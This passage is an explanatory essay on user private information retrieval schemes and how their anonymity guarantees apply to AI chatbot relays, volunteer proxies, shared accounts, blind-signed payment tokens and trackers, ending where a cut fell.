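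A simpler rule would be to open a random space and pick any of its three members, including oneself. In the Fano plane, senders would then submit a third of their own queries, and each neighbour would submit a ninth. Each linked question from an account would make its owner three times as likely to be the sender, relative to everyone else. If one account had submitted three more harmonium questions than another, its owner would be 27 times as likely to be the sender as the other account's owner.

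At the correct rate, the provider can't narrow the list at all, because each of the seven users would produce any given series of t proxies with the same probability, (1/7)ᵗ. Stokes and Farràs point out that this is the best possible result, since k can't exceed the number of users. A projective plane also needs far fewer spaces and keys than a transversal design. The plane with 91 users reaches k = 91 with 91 spaces and ten keys per user. To reach the same k, a transversal design with three members per space would need 273 users, 8,281 spaces and 91 keys per user.

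A disadvantage of self-submission is that some of a user's real questions appear in their own account. Users can then truthfully say only that most of their history isn't theirs, whereas under P2P UPIR 1 they can say that none of it is. This may matter if someone reads the history without knowing about the scheme.

Self-submission also fails in networks where each user's closed neighbourhood is unique, because the provider can run the same attack using closed neighbourhoods instead of ordinary ones. In the 12-user network, U3's questions would eventually come from U1, U2, U3, U8 and U11, and only U3 has that closed neighbourhood.

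In the Pappus network, self-submission reduces privacy. Without it, the provider can't tell which of U1, U2 and U3 is asking U3's harmonium questions. But if U3 submits even one of them personally, the provider can rule out U1 and U2, because neither shares a space with U3. That leaves U3 and U3's neighbours, and further questions let the provider rule out the neighbours.

Three more spaces would fix this, one for each of the three groups. Every two of the nine users would then share a space, and the correct self-submission rate would be 1/9. The table compares the smallest anonymity set after a long linked series:

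| Network | Users | Spaces | k without self-submission | k with self-submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube network | 12 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Fano plane | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Pappus configuration | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Pappus with three extra spaces | 9 | 12 | 1 | 9 |

A designer therefore has to choose the network and the submission rule together.

### Choosing a proxy from the whole community

Swanson and Stinson use a simpler rule that gives the same rate. For each query, the sender picks a proxy uniformly at random from all v users, including the sender. They prove that the provider then learns nothing about the sender from the proxy:

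Pr[sender = i | proxy = j] = Pr[sender = i] for all users i and j.

The proof has three steps:

1. Whoever the sender is, each user becomes the proxy with probability 1/v. So Pr[proxy = j | sender = i] = 1/v.
2. This is the same for every sender, so Pr[proxy = j] is also 1/v.
3. By Bayes' rule, Pr[sender = i | proxy = j] = (1/v) × Pr[sender = i] / (1/v) = Pr[sender = i].

The same reasoning applies to linked queries if senders choose a new proxy independently for each query. Every sender would produce a given series of t proxies with probability 1/vᵗ, so the provider would learn no more from the whole series than from a single query. More computing power wouldn't help the provider, because the proxies contain no information about the sender.

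However, the theorem doesn't make all users equally likely to have sent a query. If the provider already thinks there is a 40% chance that U3 asked about the harmonium, perhaps because it knows U3 collects them, the probability will still be 40% after it sees the proxies.

Swanson and Stinson first prove the theorem for balanced designs, in which every space has the same size and every two users share the same number of spaces. They then extend it to covering designs, in which every two users share at least one space and the sizes can vary. One of their examples has seven users and these eight spaces:

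{1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 5, 7}, {1, 2, 4}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}, {2, 5, 6, 7}, {1, 4, 5, 6, 7}.

In a network like this, senders have to choose the proxy before the space. If user 1 first picked one of their four spaces and then another member of that space, user 3 would get a quarter of the queries and user 6 only a sixteenth. Other senders would favour different proxies, and the provider could use these patterns to tell the senders apart. If user 1 instead picks the proxy first, and then any space they share with that proxy, everyone gets one query in seven.

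Covering designs also make it easier for people to join and leave. To remove a user, the community replaces the keys of that user's spaces, and the remaining users still form a covering design. To add a user, it finds a set of spaces that together include everybody and gives the newcomer the keys to those spaces. In the example, {2, 3} and {1, 4, 5, 6, 7} are enough, so an eighth user would need only two keys. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in large networks, but a slightly larger set works just as well. All the users must also learn about the newcomer so that they can choose from eight people instead of seven.

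The provider can still learn from changes in membership. It can rule out the eighth user as the author of a linked series that began before they joined, and anyone who left while the series was continuing. Even a temporary absence can rule someone out if the provider notices it. Stokes and Farràs recommend allowing only modest absences, because long ones weaken everyone's anonymity.

Two users don't have to share a space for one to act as the other's proxy. In the protocol of Gnilke and colleagues, senders still choose a proxy from the whole community, but other users can pass the query along from space to space. This would protect even the 12-user network from the provider. If U3 picked U6, for example, the query could go to U8 through space G, to U9 through space C and to U6 through space H. The provider would see only that U6 had submitted the query, and U6 would be equally likely to submit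 it whoever the sender was. However, more people handle each query.

### What fellow users can find out

Once senders choose their proxies this way, the layout of the network no longer affects their privacy from an honest but curious provider. *Combinatorics of Complex Maximal Determinant Matrices* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on UPIR, therefore treats curious fellow users as the main remaining problem. These users can read the queries in their own spaces, see who is supposed to submit each one and know who else has the key.

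In a space with three members, one member can sometimes work out who wrote a query. Suppose users in the Fano plane submit their own queries directly instead of posting them. If U5 then sees a query addressed to U4 in {U1, U4, U5}, U5 can tell that U1 wrote it. Swanson and Stinson offer a variant in which users also post the queries they address to themselves, each in one of their spaces chosen at random. U4 might then be the author, but U4 would post such a query in this space only a third of the time, whereas U1 would always use this space because it is the only one they share. U5 can therefore be 75% sure that U1 is the author, instead of certain. The drawback is that users show other members the text of queries they could have submitted without posting.

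This variant doesn't protect anyone who sends many linked queries. Swanson and Stinson show that if every two users share exactly one space, a single curious user can never completely rule out any of the m − 1 others in it. Gnilke and colleagues reply that the curious user can count how often each member is addressed. Within any one space, senders address queries to themselves less often than to any other member (a third as often in the Fano plane), so the member addressed least often in a linked series is probably the sender. Their argument is better, since people who remain possible but very unlikely senders don't provide much cover.

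Two curious users can identify a query's writer much faster by sharing what they see. In another of Swanson and Stinson's examples, U1 sends two linked queries, the first through the space {U1, U2, U3} and the second through {U1, U4, U5}. U2 sees the first query and U5 sees the second. Only U1 belongs to both spaces, so U2 and U5 together know that U1 wrote both queries.

Designers might try to prevent this by letting pairs of users share more than one space, but that brings back the risk from a single curious user. Earlier designers limited each pair to one shared space because of that risk.

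Swanson and Stinson also suggest permanent groups of at least t users who always belong to the same spaces. If each user in the Fano plane became a group of ten, there would be 70 users, who would still need only seven spaces, with 30 members in each. The attack by Gnilke and colleagues can't separate the members of a permanent group if senders also post the queries they address to themselves, although Gnilke and colleagues write that it extends to every scheme in which all pairs of users share a space. The members share all their spaces, so senders address queries to themselves exactly as often as to anyone else in their group. A curious outsider could work out which group the sender belonged to, but would still have ten suspects. But members of a group can read everything the others post, so they have to trust one another more than they trust the rest of the community.

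Swanson and Stinson also suggest that a proxy should sometimes move a query to another space instead of submitting it. Someone who found a query in a space could not then assume that its author was a member of that space. If each proxy submits a query with probability p, the query appears in 1/p spaces on average, so a lower p gives stronger protection but makes the service slower.

### Keeping most users at a distance

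Gnilke and colleagues make it harder for curious users to learn about others by using generalised quadrangles, networks where most pairs of users don't share a space. Any two spaces have at most one user in common. If a user doesn't belong to a space, exactly one member of that space shares another space with them.

A small example has 15 users, each named after two of the digits from 1 to 6. Three users share a space if their names contain all six digits between them, as in {12, 34, 56}. This gives 15 spaces, and two users are neighbours if their names have no digit in common. User 12 has six neighbours (34, 35, 36, 45, 46 and 56) and eight non-neighbours. If a sender and the chosen proxy aren't neighbours, a neighbour of both passes the query along.

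This layout isn't enough without encryption. Suppose user 13 sends a long series of linked queries, and user 12 reads every message in {12, 34, 56}. User 12 sees some of these queries addressed to 34 but none addressed to 56, because 13 and 56 are neighbours and use a different space. From this and the same pattern in two other spaces, user 12 learns that 45, 46 and 56 are the sender's neighbours. The only other users with those three neighbours are 13 and 23, so user 12 has narrowed the possible senders from its eight non-neighbours to two.

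Gnilke and colleagues therefore have senders encrypt each query with the proxy's public key, so that only the proxy can read it. The sender includes a new secret key for encrypting the answer, because using the sender's own public key would reveal who the sender was. User 12 can now recognise the harmonium questions only when 12 is the proxy that has to submit them. If the sender isn't a neighbour, the questions arrive equally often through all three of 12's spaces, and all eight non-neighbours remain equally likely to be the sender. If the sender is a neighbour, the questions always arrive through the same space, which leaves two possible senders.

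Encryption doesn't help much if every two users share a space. In the Fano plane, U2 would receive all of U1's linked queries through {U1, U2, U3}, and U4 would receive them through {U1, U4, U5}. By comparing these spaces, they could still identify U1, the only user in both. Two colluders would fail only if they both belonged to the space in which they received the queries. Gnilke and colleagues show that three colluders who don't all share a space can identify any other user.

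Gnilke and colleagues show that in a generalised quadrangle with v users, each user has at most about v^(3/4) neighbours, ignoring constant factors. A coalition of size O(v^(1/4 − ε)), for any small positive ε, therefore has at most about v^(1 − ε) neighbours in total. As v grows, these neighbours become a vanishing share of the community, and the coalition can't tell the remaining users apart.

This result describes how the protection grows, and the implied numbers are modest. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, and that of a million is about 32. The coalition's own neighbours are also still at risk. If all the members of one space colluded, every other user would be a neighbour of one of them.

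*Combinatorics of Complex Maximal Determinant Matrices* compares several families of these networks. The weakest of the classical families it considers reaches an exponent of only 1/4 − ε, while the best of those with more than two spaces per user reaches 2/5 − ε. A plain grid does better, with 1/2 − ε. If 10,000 users are arranged in 100 rows and 100 columns, and each row and each column is a space, there are only 200 spaces and each user needs two keys.

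If five users in different rows and columns collude, the other 9,995 fall into three classes:

| Position of the sender | Users affected | Suspects left |
|---|---|---|
| Not in any colluder's row or column | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| In the row or column of one colluder | 950 | 95 |
| In one colluder's row and another's column | 20 | 1 |

These numbers assume the encrypted protocol and a long linked series. About 90% of the users remain hidden among nearly the whole community, but 20 people have no protection from this coalition. Those 20 could not know this, because they don't know who is colluding.

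### What the guarantee against the provider assumes

With either k-anonymous neighbourhoods or uniformly chosen proxies, the provider can't work out who sent a query from who submitted it, but it may still be able to do so from other information.

**The content must not identify the author.** Stokes and Farràs assume this, because a question that mentioned the address of the only harmonium workshop in town would identify U3, whichever proxy sent it. In Swanson and Stinson's theorem, the content affects the probability that the provider assigns to each user before it considers the proxies. The theorem guarantees only that considering the proxies won't change that probability.

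Swanson and Stinson assume that the provider can't see who writes to a space or when, and that no users collude with it. If the provider could see that U3 wrote to space I shortly before U5 submitted a harmonium question, it could infer little from that one coincidence. But after dozens of them, it could identify U3 as the sender without knowing anything about neighbourhoods. They also have each space decrypt and re-encrypt messages, so that an observer can't match a message that enters with one that leaves.

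**Senders should choose proxies at random and independently.** The provider learns nothing from a series of proxies if every user would produce it with the same probability. Independent, uniform choices are the simplest way to ensure this. Picking one proxy at random and keeping it would also work, but that proxy could then read the whole series of queries.

Users can easily break the condition by making exceptions. In the Fano plane, a user might submit questions about the weather personally but always send embarrassing ones through somebody else. They might still submit one in seven of all their queries themselves, but none of the embarrassing ones would come from their own account. If the provider could link the embarrassing questions, it could identify the user as the one whose account never submitted any of them.

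## What the guarantee means for AI relays, volunteer proxies and shared accounts

Applying these results to a real service requires knowing which accounts can submit a given person's prompts, who knows that list of accounts, and how many people share it. On their privacy pages, operators describe what they remove from a prompt, but not how many people could have sent it. The entries below are therefore inferences from UPIR theory, not figures from the services.

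| Route | Accounts that can submit a user's prompts | Who could know this | Possible senders after a long linked series |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | The relay's | Everyone, since it is the same for all users | Everyone who used the relay throughout |
| Volunteers, any of whom can serve anyone | Every volunteer's | Everyone | Every user, if nobody stands out by avoiding their own account |
| Volunteers chosen by region, language or habit | A few volunteers' | Whoever assigns them | The users with the same few volunteers |
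| Shared account | The shared one | The provider | The household or team |

### A relay puts everyone in one space

In UPIR terms, a relay is a community with a single space, where one member submits everything. The provider receives U3's harmonium questions from the relay, as it would anyone else's. As with uniformly chosen proxies, the provider therefore learns nothing about the sender from the proxy's identity. There is no unique neighbourhood to find, so this holds even if the provider links a thousand questions.

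This protects users from the provider as effectively as the best networks in the previous section, and users don't have to manage any keys. But the relay's operator may see both the text and the sender's address, which puts them in a much stronger position than a curious member of a UPIR space.

Duck.ai, run by the search company DuckDuckGo, is a relay of this kind for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and others. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the service removes IP addresses and other personal metadata, so prompts appear to come from DuckDuckGo. It doesn't store chats by default. The model providers have agreed not to train on chats and to delete them immediately after answering, but OpenAI and Anthropic may hold them in short-term memory for up to an hour, and Anthropic may keep them longer where the law requires it or to combat malicious use. DuckDuckGo's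 *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, updated in November 2026, sets a looser general limit of 30 days, also with exceptions.

The policy also states that nobody, including DuckDuckGo, can tell which user submitted a prompt. The design ensures this for the model providers, as long as the text doesn't identify the user. But DuckDuckGo's servers receive the user's IP address along with an ordinary text chat, so the company's claim about itself is a promise about its own conduct.

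The anonymity set for a Duck.ai prompt can also be smaller than the whole user base. Anyone can use Claude Haiku 5.5 there, but only Pro subscribers can use Claude Opus 5.5. When Anthropic receives a prompt for Opus from Duck.ai, it can rule out every free user.

DuckDuckGo keeps some statistics that resemble the medical records in Sweeney's example. It takes a random sample of messages, has the model provider sort them into about 40 topics, and discards the text. With each topic it stores the hour, model, subscription plan, platform, and approximate country and language. DuckDuckGo says it can't connect these data to a person, but the combination could still be unique. For example, only one Pro subscriber in Iceland might have asked a health question in Finnish from a Linux computer at 4 a.m. Someone who knew that this person was using Duck.ai then could learn the topic. The harm would usually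 be small. The record doesn't contain the question, and the records don't form a series because DuckDuckGo samples each message separately.

Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser, works similarly. Brave says the browser sends the latest prompt, the conversation so far and, when necessary, text from the page the user is viewing. Free users don't need an account. When Brave launched Leo on desktop, it said that requests pass through a reverse proxy, an intermediate server that separates them from users' addresses. McAlister writes in *Building Browser AI* that Brave doesn't log IP addresses or keep records of how people use Leo. If Brave controls both the reverse proxy and the servers behind it, users still have to trust the company not to combine what the two receive.

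Putting all customers behind one provider account can also expose them to one another. To save computation, providers store their work on the beginning of a long prompt and reuse it when the same account sends another prompt that begins the same way. They also report how many tokens (word fragments) they reused. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether one relay customer could use this report to learn about another. They created two customers, Alice and Bob. Alice sent a long random text, Bob sent the same text, Alice sent it again, and Bob sent an unrelated one. If the provider reported reuse for only the second and third requests, Bob had detected that someone else had sent the text.

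The test succeeded on all five open-source relay programs run with a shared provider account, for both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, it succeeded for 12 of the 28 model listings tested. Bob doesn't learn Alice's name, so she remains hidden among the customers who share the account. But if he already has a copy of a confidential document, he can confirm that one of them is using it.

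Sun and colleagues recommend giving each customer a separate storage area or a label that the provider uses to keep customers apart. By inference, a permanent label would damage anonymity, because the provider could use it to link all of a customer's prompts without reading them. A new label for each conversation would avoid this, but the provider could then reuse less of its earlier computation.

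### Paying without linking the payment to the prompt

A relay that charges has to check that users have paid. Looking up an account for each prompt links the prompt to a payment card. Blind signatures avoid this link by letting the relay sign a token without seeing it. Privacy Guides' *Privacy Pass* (2025) compares this to signing an envelope wrapped in carbon paper.

One version uses RSA, a common method for digital signatures. Suppose the relay's public exponent is 3, its private exponent is 7, and everyone calculates modulo 33, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

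1. The user's software picks a random token, 5, and a random mask, 2. It sends the relay 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
2. The relay deducts one credit from the user's account and signs the 7 by raising it to its private exponent. The remainder of 7⁷ is 28.
3. The software divides 28 by the mask to get 14. This is the relay's signature on the original token, since the remainder of 5⁷ is also 14.
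4. Later, the software sends a prompt with the numbers 5 and 14, but no name. The relay checks that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, marks the token as spent and forwards the prompt.

The relay saw 7 and 28 when the user paid, and it sees 5 and 14 when the user sends a question. It can't match the two pairs, because another customer's token could also have become 7 with a different mask.

*Privacy Pass* is an internet standard for single-use tokens like these. *Anonymous credentials* (2026) describes it as the first large-scale deployment of anonymous credentials and compares its tokens to wristbands, which show only that the wearer has one. Leo's paid version also uses unlinkable tokens to check subscriptions, so Brave can't connect a purchase to the prompts that follow.

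Even a perfect token hides its user only among the people who hold unspent ones. If a new relay has sold tokens to only one customer, it knows who sent the first prompt. In a small service, timing can also identify a user, for example if someone spends a token a few seconds after every purchase by the same customer. Users can avoid this by buying tokens well in advance.

The Open Anonymity Project also uses blind signatures, but it keeps its own servers from seeing the prompts. In *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, an episode of the podcast The Brave Technologist, the project's co-creator Ken Liu argues that a relay that reads prompts becomes another central place where people's data accumulate. According to the project's *oa-chat*, the user's browser exchanges a blind-signed ticket for a temporary access key, then uses the key to send prompts to OpenRouter,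 which passes them to the model provider. The project's *Open Anonymity Station* software accepts the tickets and issues the keys.

The project calls this "unlinkable inference" and claims that an observer can't tell whether 100 requests came from one person, 100 people or any number in between, which is too strong as a general statement. The browser gets one new key per session, so anyone who sees the key can link the requests in that session. The keys also don't hide the user's network address. If the browser connects to OpenRouter directly, OpenRouter can see that 100 sessions came from the same address, so the user also needs Tor or a similar service. What people write can also link their sessions, even if the keys and addresses don't.

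### Credits that expose only cheaters

Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose a prepaid system without single-use tokens. A user deposits money once under a secret number. With each request, the user sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the user owns one of the registered deposits and has enough money left:

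(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R,

where i is the number of earlier requests, C is the maximum price of a request, D is the deposit and R is the total of the user's refunds so far.

Suppose the deposit is $100 and the maximum price is $1, but each request costs only 20 cents. Refunding 80 cents after each request lets the user make 496 requests instead of 100. The server can verify that each request came from a depositor with enough credit, but it could be any depositor who has enough left.

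The system also has to stop people from using the same credit twice. Every request includes a point (x, y) on a straight line, y = s + ax, where s is the user's secret number, a depends on the secret and the request's position in the sequence, and x depends on the message. One point doesn't reveal the line, so honest users stay hidden. But a user who makes two different requests with the same credit reveals two points on it, say (3, 32) and (8, 57). The slope is then 25/5 = 5, and the secret is 32 − 3 × 5 = 17. Anyone who knows the secret can claim the user's deposit, so a cheater risks losing that money.

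In the discussion below the proposal, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, identified two ways to link requests despite the proofs. The first was a flaw in a later version of the proposal, which kept each user's refunds as an encrypted total. The server signed this total after one request and received the same encrypted number with the next, so it could link all of a user's requests. Crapis and Buterin changed the design so that users disguise the number each time.

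The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that the server sees how long each answer is and how long it takes to produce, and these patterns may reveal which requests come from the same person. The engineer suggested limiting prompts and answers to a few fixed sizes and charging a flat price for each combination. All requests with the same combination would then look alike on the bill, much as generalisation makes patients' records look alike. He estimated that this would add 20–40% to the cost, because users would pay for text they didn't need. Identical bills alone wouldn't hide the answer times, so he also proposed padding the answers.

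### Splitting the relay in two

Tokens and credits hide who paid, but not the network address a prompt came from. To keep that address from whoever reads the prompt, a service can split the relay between two operators. The first sees the sender's address but only encrypted data. The second reads the prompt and either answers it or passes it on, but sees only the first operator's address.

For Duck.ai voice chats, DuckDuckGo connects the user to the model provider through a link it can't decrypt, so it knows the user's IP address but not what is said. The provider hears the conversation without getting the address, but the user's voice may identify them better than the address would.

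In *LLM-Tor*, the developer prince776 uses Tor in place of the first operator. Customers buy credits under their own names, exchange them for blind-signed tokens and spend the tokens over Tor. The relay's operator sees every prompt and knows who the customers are, but can't tell which customer sent which prompt. *SharedRequest* (2026) also hides the private parts of a prompt from the intermediary. Users encrypt those parts for the provider and leave only the general instruction readable. The intermediary groups requests with the same instruction, adds some invented ones and sends the provider a shuffled batch.

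A split relay protects nobody if the two operators combine their records. An observer who can watch the traffic on both sides may be able to link senders to prompts without the operators' help, since a prompt leaves the relay shortly after it arrives. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (Liao, 2025) addresses this with a mix network, which adds random delays and constant decoy traffic. The system also releases answers at fixed intervals, so an observer can't recognise a request by how long the model took. But the model's operator has to take part in the network, which limits its use with ordinary commercial chatbots.

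### Volunteers with their own accounts

Of these systems, ProxyGPT is the closest to UPIR. A central broker passes messages between users and volunteers. Encryption hides the prompts from the broker, and Tor hides the users' addresses. Volunteers do see the prompts, and a dishonest one could make up answers, so ProxyGPT audits volunteers using cryptographic proofs that an answer came from the chatbot's website. Users pay with e-cash, digital coins based on blind signatures, and volunteers can spend the coins they earn on their own prompts. All this makes the prototype slower than using a chatbot directly.

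If any volunteer can serve any user, and the software chooses among volunteers uniformly, all users have the same neighbourhood. But the payment system encourages people to be both users and volunteers, which could bring back the weakness of the projective planes. Suppose 50 users all volunteer, and nobody's prompts go to their own account. In a long series of linked conversations, the sender's account is the only one that never appears. The provider would need about 220 conversations on average to see all 49 other accounts, but it would rule out about 31 people after only 50 conversations.

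Self-submission would solve this if the software sent one in 50 of each person's conversations to their own account. Users who don't volunteer also provide cover. They never submit anything, so the absence of their accounts doesn't let the provider rule them out. The provider may also have trouble listing them, whereas it has an account for every volunteer. Pham and colleagues note that in a peer-to-peer system, the provider may know the identity of every possible author.

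The software might also have good reasons not to choose volunteers uniformly. A nearby volunteer may respond faster, and one who speaks the user's language can check the prompt before submitting it. Some may pay for better models. Each of these preferences makes the neighbourhoods smaller. Imagine a network with 60 users and 12 volunteers, and consider a German-speaking user in Europe:

| How the software chooses | Volunteers available | Possible senders after a long series | Degree of anonymity |
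|---|---|---|---|
| Any volunteer | 12 | 60 | 1 |
| Same region | 6 | 30 | 0.83 |
| Same region and language | 3 | 8 | 0.51 |
| The same two of those three every time | 2 | 3 | 0.27 |

The last column is the entropy measure from the ProxyGPT paper, where 1 means that all 60 users are equally likely.

In the last row, the software uses sticky routing, so it keeps sending a user's prompts to the same volunteers. The three German-speaking volunteers are V1, V2 and V3. Three users always use V1 and V2, three use V1 and V3, and two use V2 and V3. A question sent through V1 could have come from six users. If the provider links it to a question sent through V3, only three possible senders remain. If the questions went to a paid model, and only one of those three users ever uses one, the provider has found the sender.

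To do this, the provider needs to know which users are assigned to which volunteers. The broker would know the assignments if it made them, but an honest-but-curious provider would have to learn them some other way. Even without the assignments, the provider could use the routing to link questions. If two accounts regularly submitted German questions about the same few subjects, it could guess that the questions came from the same small group of users.

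Matching by language probably reduces anonymity less than the table suggests, because a prompt in German already indicates that its author speaks German. Sticky routing, however, reveals information that the prompt doesn't. A commercial relay could make the same mistake if it had several accounts with a provider and always sent a given customer's prompts through the same account.

### Shared accounts and who was online

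Everyone who shares an account has the same proxy, the account itself, so no series of questions can reveal the sender through the choice of proxy. But the anonymity set is only as large as the household or team, and a private chat mode doesn't make it larger. On *The Brave Technologist*, the Open Anonymity Project's other creator, Erik Chi, says that ChatGPT's incognito mode removes chats from the visible history but that OpenAI can still connect them to the account. The mode may hide a question from the rest of the family, but the provider can still see it.

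The set shrinks further if an observer knows who was online when each linked question arrived. The provider might learn this from the devices that are signed in. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eva share an account, and one of them asks a series of questions about driving with epilepsy:

| Question | Members online | Possible senders so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 p.m. | All five | All five |
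| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | Ben, Carla, Dev | Ben, Carla, Dev |
| Friday, 11:30 p.m. | Ana, Carla, Dev | Carla, Dev |
| Sunday, 8 a.m. | Carla, Eva | Carla |

The intersection attack also works with online times instead of proxies. If n people share an account or relay, and each person other than the sender is online for any given question with probability p, an average of (n − 1)pᵗ other suspects remain after t linked questions. For a household of five with p = 1/2, the average is 1 after two questions and 0.25 after four.

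A larger group helps only a little. If a relay has 100,000 users and each is online a tenth of the time, on average about one other suspect remains after five questions. If half the users were online at each question, fewer than one would remain after 17. The formula treats people's schedules as independent, but many people go online at the same times of day, so in practice the set shrinks more slowly.

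The important difference between a relay and a shared account is who can see when people are online. The model provider sees only the relay, but the relay's operator and users' internet providers might be able to see when each user connects. Wolinsky and colleagues' example of an administrator who identifies an anonymous blogger would also apply here.

Knowing when people were subscribed helps an observer identify a sender much less than knowing when they were online. Suppose a relay has 10,000 subscribers, a tenth of whom leave each month, and one of them sends a linked series of queries over six months. An observer with a complete list of subscribers for every month would still have about 5,300 suspects.

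### Trackers that read the chat page

The observer may also be a tracker, a piece of code on a chatbot's website that reports visitors' activity to an advertising or analytics company. For *Penny for Your Prompts* (2027), Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026. They asked questions on each site and searched the browser's outgoing traffic for the prompt and the title the site gave the conversation. Trackers received the title from 21 sites and the exact prompt from nine.

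Much of this may be accidental. Trackers routinely report the title of the page a visitor is reading. On a news site, the title is a headline, but on a chatbot site it may be a summary of the user's question.

Trackers can often connect these titles to a name. Of the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 exposed conversations, and 11 of those also sent the user's email address to a tracker. On eight of the 11, the same company received both. You.com and Writesonic sent both in a single request, and on four other sites the company could match them through a shared identifier such as a cookie. On the remaining two, the company would have had to guess the match from something like the user's IP address. The same problem affected specialised services such as AI Lawyer, a legal assistant that sent Meta and ByteDance the conversation title and the user's email address together.

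These figures come from a small number of sessions on each site, with all cookies accepted, and websites change. ChatGPT and Grok were among the sites that exposed titles, but both had removed the trackers before Bekos and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment. The researchers also tested DuckDuckGo's chat service and did not find it exposing conversations.

A relay that forwards prompts through a provider's programming interface avoids the trackers on the provider's website, because the user never opens that site. The relay's own website could still contain trackers, which would collect the prompt before the relay removed any identifying details. The number of people the provider had to consider as possible senders would not protect the user from those trackers.

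ProxyGPT opens the chatbot's website in the volunteer's browser, so a tracker on the site could link the title of the delivery driver's epilepsy question to the volunteer's email address. The driver would remain hidden, but an advertising company might conclude that the volunteer had epilepsy.

### Abuse and identity checks

Anonymity makes it harder to stop people who misuse a model. If somebody uses Duck.ai to ask for help with a weapon, the model provider can refuse the request, but it can't ban the person because it can't tell which DuckDuckGo user sent it. It could cut off the relay, but then everyone else who uses it would lose access too. Someone whose own account has been banned could also return through a relay. DuckDuckGo's terms prohibit harmful use and allow it to suspend users, but it can't keep someone out unless it recognises them when they return, which is harder when a relay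 keeps less information about its users.

With volunteers, the risk falls on the person whose account submits the prompt. The provider may suspend a volunteer for something a stranger asked. ProxyGPT's filter reduces this risk but won't catch everything.

LLM-Tor gives up some anonymity to deal with abuse. Each request includes two additional blind-signed tokens, one that lasts as long as the customer's account and one that changes every month. The relay can't tell whose tokens they are, but it can block them if their owner breaks the rules. It can also use them to link everything that person asks. If a single prompt reveals the person's name, the relay can attach the name to all their other prompts. The monthly token alone would limit this to a month of prompts, but the permanent one links them for the life of the account.

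Crapis and Buterin try to avoid permanent pseudonyms by adding a second deposit, which the server can destroy if a user breaks its rules. The server can't keep the money, so it gains nothing directly from false accusations, and it has to record each penalty publicly. This might deter abuse without linking a user's requests. However, the proposal doesn't explain how the system would find the right deposit, since the code attached to each request isn't supposed to be traceable to one. A user might also have to give up their anonymity to contest a penalty.

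Providers can deter abuse more simply by asking people who they are. Pham and colleagues describe real-identity registration as the industry norm for full access, and Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses and phone numbers among the data it collects at sign-up. Relays let people avoid these requirements, so providers have a reason to ask relays to check their customers too. One participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal argued that anti-money-laundering rules would make identity checks unavoidable.

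An identity check doesn't have to link a person to their prompts. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) describes a similar separation for businesses that need age checks. A business identifies itself to obtain a credential, but the credential doesn't identify the business when it is used. Persona can therefore charge for each check without being able to tell which business obtained the credential. A relay could similarly check customers' identities before selling them blind-signed tokens, limit how many each person bought, and refuse to sell to people it had already banned. But if a token arrived with a request for help with a weapon, the relay couldn't tell which customer to ban.

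## Why the content of a conversation can identify its author

No arrangement of proxies protects a user whose linked queries together reveal who wrote them. Stokes and Farràs reasonably exclude such series of queries from their analysis of networks, but people who talk to a hosted model about their work, health and family may write one in a single afternoon.

### What remains when the proxies reveal nothing

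Bayes' rule separates what the provider learns from the text from what it learns from the route. For each user i, three numbers matter: how likely i was to be the sender before the prompt arrived, how likely i would be to write this text, and how likely i's prompts would be to come through these proxies. If users choose proxies without regard to what they are writing, the probability that i is the sender is proportional to the product:

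Pr[sender = i | text, proxies] ∝ Pr[sender = i] × Pr[text | i] × Pr[proxies | i].

With uniformly chosen proxies or a single relay, the last factor is the same for every user. It therefore cancels, which leaves

Pr[sender = i | text, proxies] = Pr[sender = i] × Pr[text | i] / Σⱼ (Pr[sender = j] × Pr[text | j]).

Swanson and Stinson's theorem covers only the proxies. The probability that user i writes a given text, Pr[text | i], can still differ enormously between users. For example, U3 is quite likely to write a long message about harmonium bellows, which most people will never do.

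Pham and colleagues study an attribution attack in which the provider looks for the user most likely to have sent a given prompt. They measured how often such an attack succeeds.

### Two facts among 10,000 users

Suppose a relay has 10,000 users, all equally likely to have sent a prompt. The author mentions being a marine engineer, which is true of 1 in 200 users, and living in a certain town, which is true of 1 in 50. Fifty users match the first fact and 200 match the second. If the two facts are independent, the expected number of users who match both is 10,000 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 1.

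The provider knows that the author matches the details in the text, and each of the other 9,999 users matches with probability 1/10,000, so on average one other user also matches. The author is the only match about 37% of the time. If the provider can list the matching users and picks one at random, it will be right about 63% of the time, compared with once in 10,000 attempts before reading the text.

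Professions and towns usually aren't independent. The correct calculation multiplies the 50 marine engineers by the share of marine engineers who live in the town:

| Town | Share of the engineers who live there | Expected matches | Chance that nobody else matches the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection with the profession | 1 in 50 | 1 | 37% |
| A port with a large shipyard | 1 in 2 | 25 | Almost zero |
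| Far from the sea | 1 in 500 | 0.1 | 90% |

If two users each mention that they are engineers and live in a town of the same size, many people may fit the description of the one in a port, while the one who lives inland is probably the only match. Users therefore find it hard to judge their own risk, because they would have to know how unusual their combination of details is among people they have never met.

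The clues can also be wrong, because people ask questions for their friends. The delivery driver in the earlier example might be asking about a colleague's epilepsy. Suppose two users match the clues in a prompt, and one prompt in ten describes some other user of the relay, chosen at random, instead of its author. Each of the two then has a 45% chance of being the author, and the other 9,998 users share the remaining 10%. Nobody has been ruled out, but the degree of anonymity, which would be 1 if all the users were equally likely, is only 0.2.

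The provider also needs some idea of who the candidates are. An honest-but-curious provider doesn't normally have a relay's customer list. If the candidates were all 60 million people in a country, the same two facts would leave about 6,000. Two more independent facts, each true of 1 person in 50, would leave two or three, and a web search might be enough to find them.

### Each turn contains the earlier ones

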